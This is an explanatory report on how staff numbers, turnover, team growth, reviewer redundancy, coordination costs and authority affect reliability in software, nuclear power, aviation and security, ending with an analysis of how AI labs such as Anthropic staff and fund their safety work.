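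*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015) describes a study of whether familiarity among teammates matters at Wipro, an Indian software services company. The study covered 1,004 development projects and 11,376 employees. It used personnel records to determine who had worked together, and its performance measures included the number of defects in each team's software. More familiar teams performed better, but members' years at the company did not consistently predict performance. A hiring manager who looks only at length of service could therefore miss the kind of experience that helps most.

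Experience in a particular role also helped. strategy+business' *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams* concludes that leaders should give managers roles they have held before and build teams from people who have already worked together. Staats later found, in *Unpacking Team Familiarity* (2012), that familiarity improved performance more when team members had gained it working in the same location rather than in different ones.

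Keeping a team together may not cause all of the improvement. Managers may break up teams that work badly and keep the good ones, so some of the familiarity could result from good performance. The finding still suggests that people with similar CVs are not interchangeable. A company that lays off part of a team can restore the headcount by hiring equally qualified replacements, but the new members will have to build up familiarity from the beginning.

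### Departures and newcomers in software

Studies of software can separate the effects of people leaving and people joining, because version control systems record who changed each piece of code. Audris Mockus did this in 2010 for a large telephone-switching project at Avaya, and Aranda (2011) summarises the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Code was more likely to have customer-reported defects if people had recently left the organisation that worked on it. Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Mockus found that the code's technical complexity mattered most, but that his measures of organisational change still explained over 20 per cent of the variation in which code had faults.

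The result did not hold when Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby repeated the study on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015). After adjusting for the number of people who shared responsibility for the code, they found fewer defects in parts of the browser where more developers had left, and also where more had joined. The number sharing responsibility was closely linked to how many people came and went, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

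The circumstances were also very different, as Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing while Chrome's team was growing fast. Someone who loses their job at short notice has little time or reason to explain their code to a successor, whereas someone who leaves a growing team by choice may hand it over properly. Mockus's result may therefore partly reflect layoffs rather than turnover in general. The Chrome study did confirm that code had more defects when the people who worked on it had less expertise.

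A third study, *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015), examined five large open-source projects and found that software quality was lower where newcomers had been more active. It measured how much code newcomers had changed instead of counting them, because a few developers do most of the work in such projects. Open-source projects are easy to join, so their newcomers may get less training than a company's new employees. But the study measured quality by how often developers had to fix bugs, and newcomers often begin by fixing bugs, so part of the link may arise because buggier code gives newcomers more to do.

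In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili asked whether facts about an organisation can predict where its software will fail. They studied the 3,404 program files that made up Windows Vista, over 50 million lines of code in total. For each file they calculated eight measures, such as how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had since left Microsoft, and how concentrated its ownership was within the company. They built a statistical model from two thirds of the files and tested it on the rest.

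The model identified 84 per cent of the files that turned out to be failure-prone in the six months after release, and 86 per cent of its failure-prone labels were correct. Models based on the code did worse, including one based on how much of the code had changed, which identified 80 per cent of the failure-prone files, with 79 per cent of its labels correct. Even the number of bugs found before release predicted failures less accurately than the organisational measures.

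However, a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Microsoft may have assigned more engineers to the files that were already the most troublesome. Nagappan and colleagues also found that each of the eight measures improved the model, but the model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the measure of engineers who had left contributed. Their study supports the view that who works on software is related to how often it fails, but a manager can't use it to estimate how many failures would follow if ten engineers resigned.

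The software studies provide weaker evidence for an effect of turnover than the factory study does. Their results conflict on whether departures and newcomers do harm, and none has an event like payday that helps separate the effects of turnover from those of other things happening in an organisation.

### How growth dilutes experience

A team can become inexperienced without anyone leaving, by hiring quickly. Suppose people leave at a rate of s per year, so that if s is 0.1, about one in ten leaves each year. Suppose also that the team grows at a continuous rate of g per year, so that its size after t years is e^(gt) times its original size. A team of N people then has to hire (s + g) × N people a year to replace leavers and grow.

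A year ago the team was smaller than it is now, by a factor of e^(−g). Of the people it had then, a share e^(−s) are still there. They now make up e^(−s) × e^(−g) of the team, and everyone else has joined since:

share with under a year's tenure = 1 − e^(−(s + g))

If s is 0.1 and the team isn't growing, the share is about 10 per cent. A team that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the share is about 55 per cent. The table gives the results for other growth rates, with s still at 0.1. Median tenure is the length of service that half the team exceeds.

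| Growth per year | Share with under a year's tenure | Newcomers per 10 experienced people | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 | 6.9 years |
| 25% | 28% | 4 | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 40% | 7 | 1.4 years |
| Doubles | 55% | 12 | 10 months |
| Triples | 70% | 23 | 7 months |

The third column affects how much time experienced people spend on training. If each newcomer takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, experienced people on a stable team spend about 2 per cent of their time on training. That rises to 24 per cent on a team that doubles each year and 46 per cent on one that triples. Rapid growth therefore leaves the people who know the system best with much less time to work on it.

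When a team doubles in a year, retention can't compensate for the inexperience of its new members. Half of the team will have less than a year's tenure even if nobody leaves.

Growth also reduces the share of a team that remembers past failures. The share who were already there T years ago is e^(−(s + g)T), where s is the continuous annual rate at which staff leave and g is the continuous annual rate at which the team grows. If s is 0.1, then three years after a serious incident, 74 per cent of a team that had stayed the same size would have been there when it happened, compared with 9 per cent of a team that had doubled every year.

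The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If recent hires leave more often than long-serving staff, as often happens, a team keeps more of its experienced people than the formula predicts for the same overall turnover. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of skill, because some newcomers have done similar work for years elsewhere. It can also mislead when a team shrinks, because a team that has stopped hiring and lost half its people will have nobody with under a year's tenure and may look more experienced than it did before.

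A large team can have little experience of the component it is working on, as Windows Vista shows. Nagappan and colleagues found that only a third of Vista's engineers had written code for either of the two previous versions of Windows. On average, 31 engineers worked on each file that Vista had inherited from an earlier version. Of these, 2 had worked on the same file for the previous release, 15 had worked on other parts of Windows, and 14 had never contributed code to a released version. The engineers weren't necessarily beginners, since some had worked on other Microsoft products.

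*Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?* (Meneely, Rotella and Williams, 2011) tested how team growth affects reliability in a large Cisco networking product. The study covered five years and measured software failures per hour of customer use, a proper measure of exposure that few software studies have. The number of people who had changed the code in an eight-month period varied from 244 to 390, and newcomers made up as much as a third. Because customers discover faults long after developers introduce them, the researchers compared each month's failure rate with the team's growth 4 to 12 months earlier.

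There were fewer failures after periods with many newcomers, but more after periods in which the number of people joining rose each month. Meneely and colleagues think that a team used to training three newcomers a month can plan for three more, but has trouble when the number keeps rising. They recommend that a manager who wants to add 12 developers in three months hire four a month rather than two, then four, then six.

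The benefit of steady growth may not be real, because the product improved over the five years as the team grew and might have improved just as much with a team of constant size. This is less of a problem for the finding about acceleration, which had no significant correlation with team size. But the largest increases in failures came with major new releases, and a company may well speed up its hiring to prepare for one. The extra failures could then have come from the new features rather than the faster hiring, and there is no way to tell from only one product.

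### Whether some turnover is useful

Foucault and colleagues describe several theories in which the ideal turnover is above zero. The people who leave may be the most dissatisfied, leaving the remaining members more motivated. A team whose members never change may also keep using outdated knowledge. On one view, organisations therefore perform best with moderate turnover.

The strongest argument for turnover in safety work is probably that newcomers aren't used to things that should worry them. Someone new to NASA, for example, might have asked why foam kept striking the shuttle when the design was supposed to prevent it. Reviewers who have worked together for years can also develop shared blind spots, and a newcomer with different training makes them less likely to all miss the same problem.

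Evidence that moderate turnover is best is thin. *Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 study, compared turnover and complications at 20 intensive care units for children. The units that lost between 15 and 17.5 per cent of their nurses a year had the smallest share of patients with complications, as the theory predicts, but they may have treated healthier children. After adjustment for differences between patients, higher turnover was associated with more complications in 2022. A unit with turnover 10 per cent above the median had about 195 complications per 10,000 patient-days, compared with 185 for a unit at the median.

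That adjusted result doesn't rule out the possibility that moderate turnover is best, because fitting a single slope can miss a curved relationship, as may have happened in the early studies of airline profits. The Chrome study is also consistent with some benefit from turnover, though its authors had not expected the result. There was no such benefit at the factory, but workers who follow standard instructions on an assembly line have few opportunities to use new ideas.

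Even if newcomers bring something valuable, that is a reason to hire people and only indirectly a reason to lose them. A team can get a fresh view from an outside reviewer, or by hiring a replacement a few months before an experienced member leaves. The overlap costs an extra salary for those months. Moving people between teams in the same organisation is cheaper. It gives the new team someone who will question its habits, and the old team can still ask that person why its code looks the way it does.

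## When more staff or money does not improve reliability

When US states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. State regulators generally set a utility's prices to cover its costs, so the utility can pass the cost of an extra engineer or a new pump on to its customers. An independent producer sells at the market price and keeps whatever it saves. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The sales were therefore a test of whether stronger cost pressure always makes hazardous work more dangerous.

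### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at reactors they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends. For example, if unsafe events had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the method would attribute a fall of only 2 to the sales, because events also fell by 2 at the reactors that utilities kept. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the reactors' technology and size.

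Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of these fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also ran more of the time. Hausman cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, and *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019), a replication, confirmed that output increased. A reactor that runs more has more time in which something can go wrong. If it goes from 80 to 90 per cent of its maximum output with the same number of events, its failure rate per unit of electricity falls by 11 per cent.

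Hausman's explanation is that safe reactors were also profitable. A finished reactor costs little to run, so a shutdown loses a lot of income and saves very little. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour, each day offline costs its owner about $1.4 million. The owner therefore has a good reason to maintain any equipment whose failure would stop the reactor, but less reason to maintain equipment that matters only in a catastrophe, because the law limits what the owner would have to pay after one.

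However, the improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research. They found a much smaller and less significant effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to these issues in *Comment*. Either way, the sales did not cause the clear deterioration that critics had feared, though the data are too sparse to rule out a small one.

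These studies are good evidence against the view that profit-seeking owners run less safe plants, but much weaker evidence that staffing doesn't matter, because they compare owners rather than staffing levels. A new owner may have cut safety spending without doing harm, or may have spent the same money better. Hausman favours better management and maintenance as the explanation, but only as a hypothesis. Something similar seems to have happened at Indian coal plants. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study of states that transferred their plants to separate state-owned companies with their own management, after which forced outages fell by 25 per cent.

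Researchers also found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. One of them, Bier, cautioned in a University of Wisconsin–Madison release that it was too soon to tell how American nuclear plants would respond to deregulation.

More recent ratings of those plants look reassuring. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) reports that 30 of the 94 US reactors sell into competitive markets, where they face more financial pressure than reactors with regulated prices. In June 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) placed 91 of the 94 in the best of its five performance categories and three in the second best, so at least 27 of the 30 reactors in competitive markets had the top rating. NRC officials told GAO that performance and inspection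 findings reveal safety problems better than a company's finances do. That is probably true of problems that already affect performance, but the capability trap described earlier can stay hidden for years before performance suffers.

### Outsourced aircraft maintenance

Airlines can save money by paying other firms to maintain their aircraft. *Airline Maintenance Outsource Strategy and Aviation Safety*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, tested whether this affects safety, using data on major US passenger airlines from 1995 to 2019. The amount of maintenance an airline outsourced had no effect on its accident or incident rate, while better financial performance was associated with better safety. Mechanics, managers and regulators interviewed for the dissertation gave a similar account.

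Outsourcing moves work to another company without necessarily reducing it. An airline that dismisses 500 of its 1,000 mechanics and buys the same number of hours from a contractor has halved its headcount, but its aircraft get as much maintenance as before. The finding is therefore a reason not to use headcount as a measure of effort, and provides little evidence about what happens when an airline does less maintenance. Accidents at large US airlines are also so rare that a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

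However, the dissertation's interviews revealed weaknesses in the oversight of maintenance, mainly due to a lack of money and people. When an airline outsources repairs, somebody still has to check them, which is harder when the mechanics work for another company. NASA had this problem when it cut its own shuttle staff faster than its contractors cut theirs. Outsourcing may be safe when it is well supervised, but a count of mechanics leaves out the supervisors, who also contribute to safety.

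### Reviewers who miss the same problems

A second reviewer helps only with problems that the first one misses and the second one doesn't. Suppose each reviewer of an AI lab's flags misses a dangerous one with probability p. A share β of these misses has a cause that affects every reviewer, such as a gap in their training or a log that omits the crucial event. This kind of miss has probability βp, and extra reviewers don't reduce it. A reviewer also misses flags for individual reasons, such as a moment's inattention, with probability (1 − β)p. Two reviewers both do that with probability ((1 − β)p)². If we ignore the tiny chance that both kinds of miss coincide:

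probability that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With n reviewers, the exponent is n instead of 2. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous flags.

| Reviewers | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

If β is 0.2, one reviewer misses 1,000 of every 10,000 dangerous flags and two reviewers together miss 264. A third brings this down to 205, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 200. If the lab instead kept two reviewers and halved β, perhaps by choosing people with different training and tools, the two would miss 181.

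The value of β is an assumption here, but a lab could estimate it by mixing 1,000 flags it knows to be dangerous into the normal work and having two people review each one separately. If each reviewer misses 100 and their misses are unrelated, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have 26 in common, β is about 0.2. Some of the shared misses will be flags that are hard for anyone, and a third reviewer would struggle with those too.

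The tests at the electronics factory are an example of β close to 1. A second test machine of the same kind would also have passed the devices with misplaced batteries, so the factory needed a different kind of test.

### When extra guards weaken security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. An added guard might secretly work for the attackers and disable the other guards' defences, which would be a common-cause failure. Guards might also take less care because they expect a colleague to notice any intruder, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel better protected might take more risks, as NASA's managers did because Challenger had a backup seal.

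Sagan illustrated shirking by supposing that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that nobody had public data on how strong the effect is, and that other assumptions give very different results. Each extra guard might instead lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. The table shows the probability that at least one guard succeeds.

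| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He also argues that a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. A facility with a larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that a traitor can't act alone.

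Bunn also warns that a site expanding its guard force in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, check recruits' backgrounds less carefully, shorten training or hold down pay. This can create the same problems of overload and inexperience that extra staff are supposed to solve. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that US plants were doing these things after 2001.

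In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but they don't show how strong the effects are among real guards. Bunn suggests collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already hold. However, the guards know when they are being tested, so the data would probably miss much of the shirking.

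For now, Sagan's argument is a good reason to give each reviewer a specific responsibility, but it does little to show that a smaller team would be safer.

### The cost of coordination

People who work on the same thing have to keep one another informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks proposed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The usual explanation for this rule, known as Brooks's law, is the time people spend coordinating. Experienced staff also spend time training newcomers, which delays the project further.

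If everyone on a team of n people works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time with each colleague, each person has 40 − (n − 1)/2 hours left for other work.

| Team size | Pairs | Hours left per person | Hours left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 35.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 30.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 10.5 | 630 |

Doubling this team from 10 to 20 raises its useful hours by 72 per cent. Doubling it again adds only 34 per cent, and a team of 60 gets less done than a team of 40. Real organisations avoid most of this loss by splitting into smaller groups. Six teams of 10 would have 2,130 useful hours between them, but only if each can work without the others. Safety reviews of unrelated products may divide up easily, but an investigation of one complicated incident probably doesn't.

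Researchers disagree about how team size affects productivity in open-source software projects. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, using a very large collection of GitHub projects. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), they found that individual productivity consistently fell as teams grew, whichever measure they used. But *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output can grow faster than the number of people. The choice of projects may explain part of the disagreement, since some researchers sampled projects at random while others chose popular ones with more than 50 active developers.

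The effect of adding people may also change with team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output grew faster than the team, but less so once the team had more than 10 members. In very small teams, a new person may bring a skill that nobody else has.

None of this proves the strict form of Brooks's law. If 10 people produce 100 units of work and 20 people produce 160, each person's productivity has fallen by a fifth, but the larger team still gets 60 per cent more done. Open-source volunteers also don't have to meet deadlines, and these studies measure output rather than failures. The idea that the extra work of coordinating people makes a large safety team less reliable is therefore an inference.

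### Staff who cannot stop the work

Finding a problem prevents harm only if someone then fixes it:

problems fixed = problems found × share that managers act on

Suppose a safety team finds 20 dangerous faults a year and managers fix 10 per cent of them, or 2. If the lab hires enough people to find 30, managers will fix 3 at the same rate. If the lab keeps the same team but requires managers to fix half of the faults found, they will fix 10. Finding more faults can also reduce the influence of a team that has little to begin with, if managers start treating its reports as routine.

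US nuclear inspectors have much more power than NASA's safety office had after Challenger. The NRC has full-time inspectors at every US plant. When a plant's performance declines, the NRC sends more inspectors at the plant's expense, and it can ultimately order the plant to shut down. Hausman thinks the safety record of the sold reactors depended heavily on this power and might not have held up under a weaker regulator.

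More time for review seems to help when reviewers can withhold approval. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events once they were running. Reactors with obvious faults would probably have had both longer reviews and more events, which would make any benefit of longer review look smaller. But reviews also took longer when state governments got involved, and owners may have become more careful because their reactors were contested.

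Regulators' formal power isn't enough if they don't use it. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) contrasts nuclear power with finance, where several agencies had overlapping responsibility for the same banks before the 2008 crisis. When Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have objected but didn't. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, found jobs for friends and relatives of elected officials and persuaded government officials to have critical reports rewritten. Hiring more examiners would have achieved little while their superiors didn't want to hear about the risks.

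Taylor and Wolak think nuclear companies have a stronger reason to police one another than banks do, because an accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close. After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect every plant. Taylor and Wolak give it much of the credit for the industry's later improvement. A comparison of only two industries can't separate the effect of authority from the other differences between banks and reactors, but it does show that having many overseers does not guarantee control.

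### Where extra resources help

Together with the evidence on overload, this suggests that reliability rises steeply with added staff at first and then levels off. Extra staff prevent many failures when a team can't keep up with its work, and fewer once it has some slack. They prevent almost none when the team doesn't know what to look for or can't get anyone to act. A different kind of evidence supports each part of this pattern.

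| What limits the team | Likely effect of extra staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work | Large | Measured in hospitals, mostly without experiments |
| Nothing, as it already has slack | Small | Measured in German hospitals below the occupancy threshold, and inferred elsewhere |
| Shared blind spots | None beyond a certain point | Arithmetic, with β unmeasured |
| Coordination | Less output per person | Measured for open-source output, and inferred for failures |
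| Lack of authority | Very small | Inferred from cases and comparisons between industries |

No study has measured the whole curve in one organisation, and even the hospital threshold comes from changes in the number of patients rather than staff. The curve probably bends at different points for different teams. There is no general answer to Bunn's question about guards, which was whether there is an "elbow in the curve" and whether a site has reached it.

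An average can mislead when extra staff help only some teams. Suppose one of six teams is overloaded, and extra staff would cut its failures by 30 per cent but would not reduce failures in the other five. If all six start with the same number of failures, a study of them will find an average reduction of 5 per cent. A manager who relies on that figure will hire too few people for the overloaded team and too many for the rest.

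## How AI labs staff and fund safety work

An AI lab's safety staff do several very different jobs, so one group can be overloaded while another has time to spare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into four areas in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals and deadlines. Alignment staff try to keep models from causing harm on their own. Safeguards staff try to stop people from using the models to cause harm. Security staff protect the models from theft and sabotage, and policy staff propose rules for governments to adopt.

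Some tasks belong to more than one area. Before a release, red-teamers attack the model and its filters to find weaknesses that a criminal might use. After release, other staff monitor what the model does, investigate suspicious patterns across many accounts, and respond when something goes wrong. The flag reviewers in the earlier examples would be safeguards staff.

Flag review, model testing and alignment research become overloaded for different reasons. The number of flags grows with the number of users, while the testing workload depends on how many models the lab launches and how much time it allows for testing each one. Alignment research has no queue, so a shortage of researchers produces no visible backlog. Doubling the alignment team would not reduce the flag reviewers' workload.

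### A count of 373 people

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent.

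The method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely and included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. Some of these people may do little safety work or may not be employees. But a web search misses anyone whose online profile is out of date or doesn't mention safety. A lab that encourages its staff to publish will also seem to have more safety staff than one that discourages it, so the count is a poor basis for ranking the labs.

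OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of its employees whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. xAI didn't respond.

The companies are probably right that Glass.ai missed people, but the true share would reach 10 per cent only if it had missed two out of every three. The labs could settle the matter from their own payroll records. They may have stayed silent because the true figures are embarrassing, or only because they don't want competitors to know how they divide their staff. Either way, outsiders have no better source than a web search.

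### How the definition changes the share

Palazzolo, a reporter at the news site The Information, put Anthropic's total staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff would be about 4 per cent of that. Whether that is a reasonable estimate depends mostly on who counts as safety staff. The table shows an invented lab with 3,000 employees, and each row adds another group to those counted in the rows above it.

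| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 90 | 3% |
| Also people who test models before release | 150 | 5% |
| Also people who run misuse filters and review flags | 300 | 10% |
| Also security engineers | 450 | 15% |
| Also 600 engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety, counted by time | 570 | 19% |
| The same 600 engineers, counted as whole people | 1,050 | 35% |

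The lab does the same work in every row, but depending on the definition used, its critics could truthfully say that 3 per cent of its staff work on safety and its press office could say 35 per cent. A change over time is therefore more informative than a single figure, if the lab keeps the same definition.

Even if safety teams keep a constant share of a company's staff, each member's workload can grow. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If its safety staff had grown exactly as fast as the rest of the company, each of them would have had almost five times as much business to cover. Revenue is only a rough guide to how many flags arrive or accounts need investigating, but the work probably grew faster than the number of people.

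Automation can partly make up for having fewer safety staff. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who tried to defeat its biological weapons filters for a bounty. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is the company's own account of a narrow task, and finding known kinds of weakness is probably easier to automate than noticing a new kind. Still, a lab that replaced ten red-teamers with such a system might test its filters more thoroughly despite having fewer safety staff.

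Headcount predicts output better for some jobs than for others. Two flag reviewers can review about twice as many flags as one, but two researchers don't necessarily make twice as many discoveries. Olson points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and that about a dozen of DeepMind's 4,000 staff did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She argues that such projects win companies far more attention than their staffing would suggest. However, the protein research also shows how much a very small team can achieve.

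### Safety work inside other teams

Anthropic told Olson that safety is part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". The roadmap fits this description, since many of its goals require people in different departments to work together. xAI goes further and holds that safety is everyone's job.

A good argument for embedding safety work in this way is that an engineer who is training a model can remove a hazard while the design is still easy to change. Leveson and colleagues found that this is usually cheaper and more effective than adding backups later. The engineer also knows the system better than a reviewer who first sees it shortly before launch.

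Suppose an engineer is meant to spend eight hours a week on safety but also has a launch deadline. If the launch is running late, she will be tempted to spend those hours on it, which is how teams fall into the capability trap. A staff count wouldn't show the change, because her job title stays the same. Managers can't divert a full-time tester as easily, although they can still give him less time for each test.

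Embedded staff are less independent because they report to the managers whose work they check, as NASA's safety staff did before the loss of Columbia. If everyone is responsible for safety, each person may assume that someone else has done the check. Sagan feared this would happen among guards at nuclear sites.

These objections are much stronger against a lab that has only embedded safety work than against one that also has specialists. A lab could also answer some of them by recording how many hours its engineers spend on safety and naming one person who must approve each important decision.

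Outsiders also do some of the safety work. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists with access similar to an employee's. A count of Anthropic's employees would omit them, though their independence may make them better placed than most employees to criticise a launch.

### Computing power, money and time

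In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to research how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and made an unusually specific promise to use 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research. According to Olson, it dissolved the team within a year, and the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Dissolving the team removed the group with the strongest reason to insist on the full 20 per cent, though it doesn't show how much computing power the team had received.

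A lab's promise to give safety research a percentage of its computing power is hard to check unless the lab says what the percentage applies to. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20 per cent, and its total doubles every year. After three years it has 800 units. If the promise covers only the original 100, safety research gets 20 units, or 2.5 per cent of the new total. If the promise covers the lab's total as it grows, safety research gets 160 units.

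The lab also has to define safety research. A filter that checks every customer's request uses computing power. If the lab counts that as safety research, the share of computing power used for safety could rise with sales even if researchers get no extra chips.

Some researchers have proposed that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A third of that would be about $3 billion, which overstates what the proposal would require because the total includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

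Salaries for safety specialists are small compared with the computing bill. If each of the 119 people that Glass.ai counted cost Anthropic $1 million a year, which is only an assumption, they would have cost about $60 million over the same six months, less than 1 per cent of that bill. Doubling the number of specialists would add little to Anthropic's spending on salaries and computing, but the company would also have to find chips for their experiments.

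In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks. He gives no number, so the phrase could mean a tenth of the company's work or nearly half.

Anthropic isn't short of cash. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, studied the prospectus that the company filed before it sold shares to the public. He reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Not all of that is available for safety work, because the company has also agreed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over the coming years, but a hundred more salaries would add little to those commitments.

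A rich company can still have too few security engineers. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on extremely secure computer networks from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for speeding up other security improvements. It judged that the other work would do more for safety, and it may well have been right, but with enough spare security engineers it could have done both at once.

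By October Anthropic considered the postponed work broadly complete, although it had put little effort into the physical security that such a network would need and had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also deliberately stopped checking a sample of its models' training data for problems. That check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. There may have been nothing left to find, or the check and the reviews may have missed the same problems. Anthropic could find out by planting known problems in the data, as in the earlier example with flags.

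Labs can also give safety work more time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a long time in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

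According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the extra six weeks from the delay to make the staffing changes. Without the delay, the transfers would have left people's old teams short-handed just as training began.

Adding 100 people to the 119 that Glass.ai counted is an increase of about 84%, but the percentage is much smaller if Anthropic was right that the count was far too low. The new arrivals know how the models work, but many are probably new to safety work and will take up some of their colleagues' time. The increase will last only if they stay after training starts in January.

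### What job postings show

A lab's job advertisements give some idea of where it expects to grow, but they don't include transfers within the company. In a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the jobs that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. They compared "go-to-market" jobs, which involve selling AI and helping customers use it, with those advertised a year earlier.

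| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customer support, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and customer support, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were both advertising more jobs in sales than in any other category. Technical jobs helping customers adopt AI had grown especially fast, from 5 to 11 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI.

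These figures don't show that either company was cutting research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 per cent of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. If it had previously advertised 200 jobs, a fifth of them in research, the number of research jobs would have risen from 40 to about 50 while their share of the total fell by almost two thirds.

Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single job advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that 20 openings could mean a large, growing team or a new team with no members yet. They don't give safety its own category. Safety jobs could be in research, engineering, security or policy, so a low research share doesn't necessarily mean little safety hiring.

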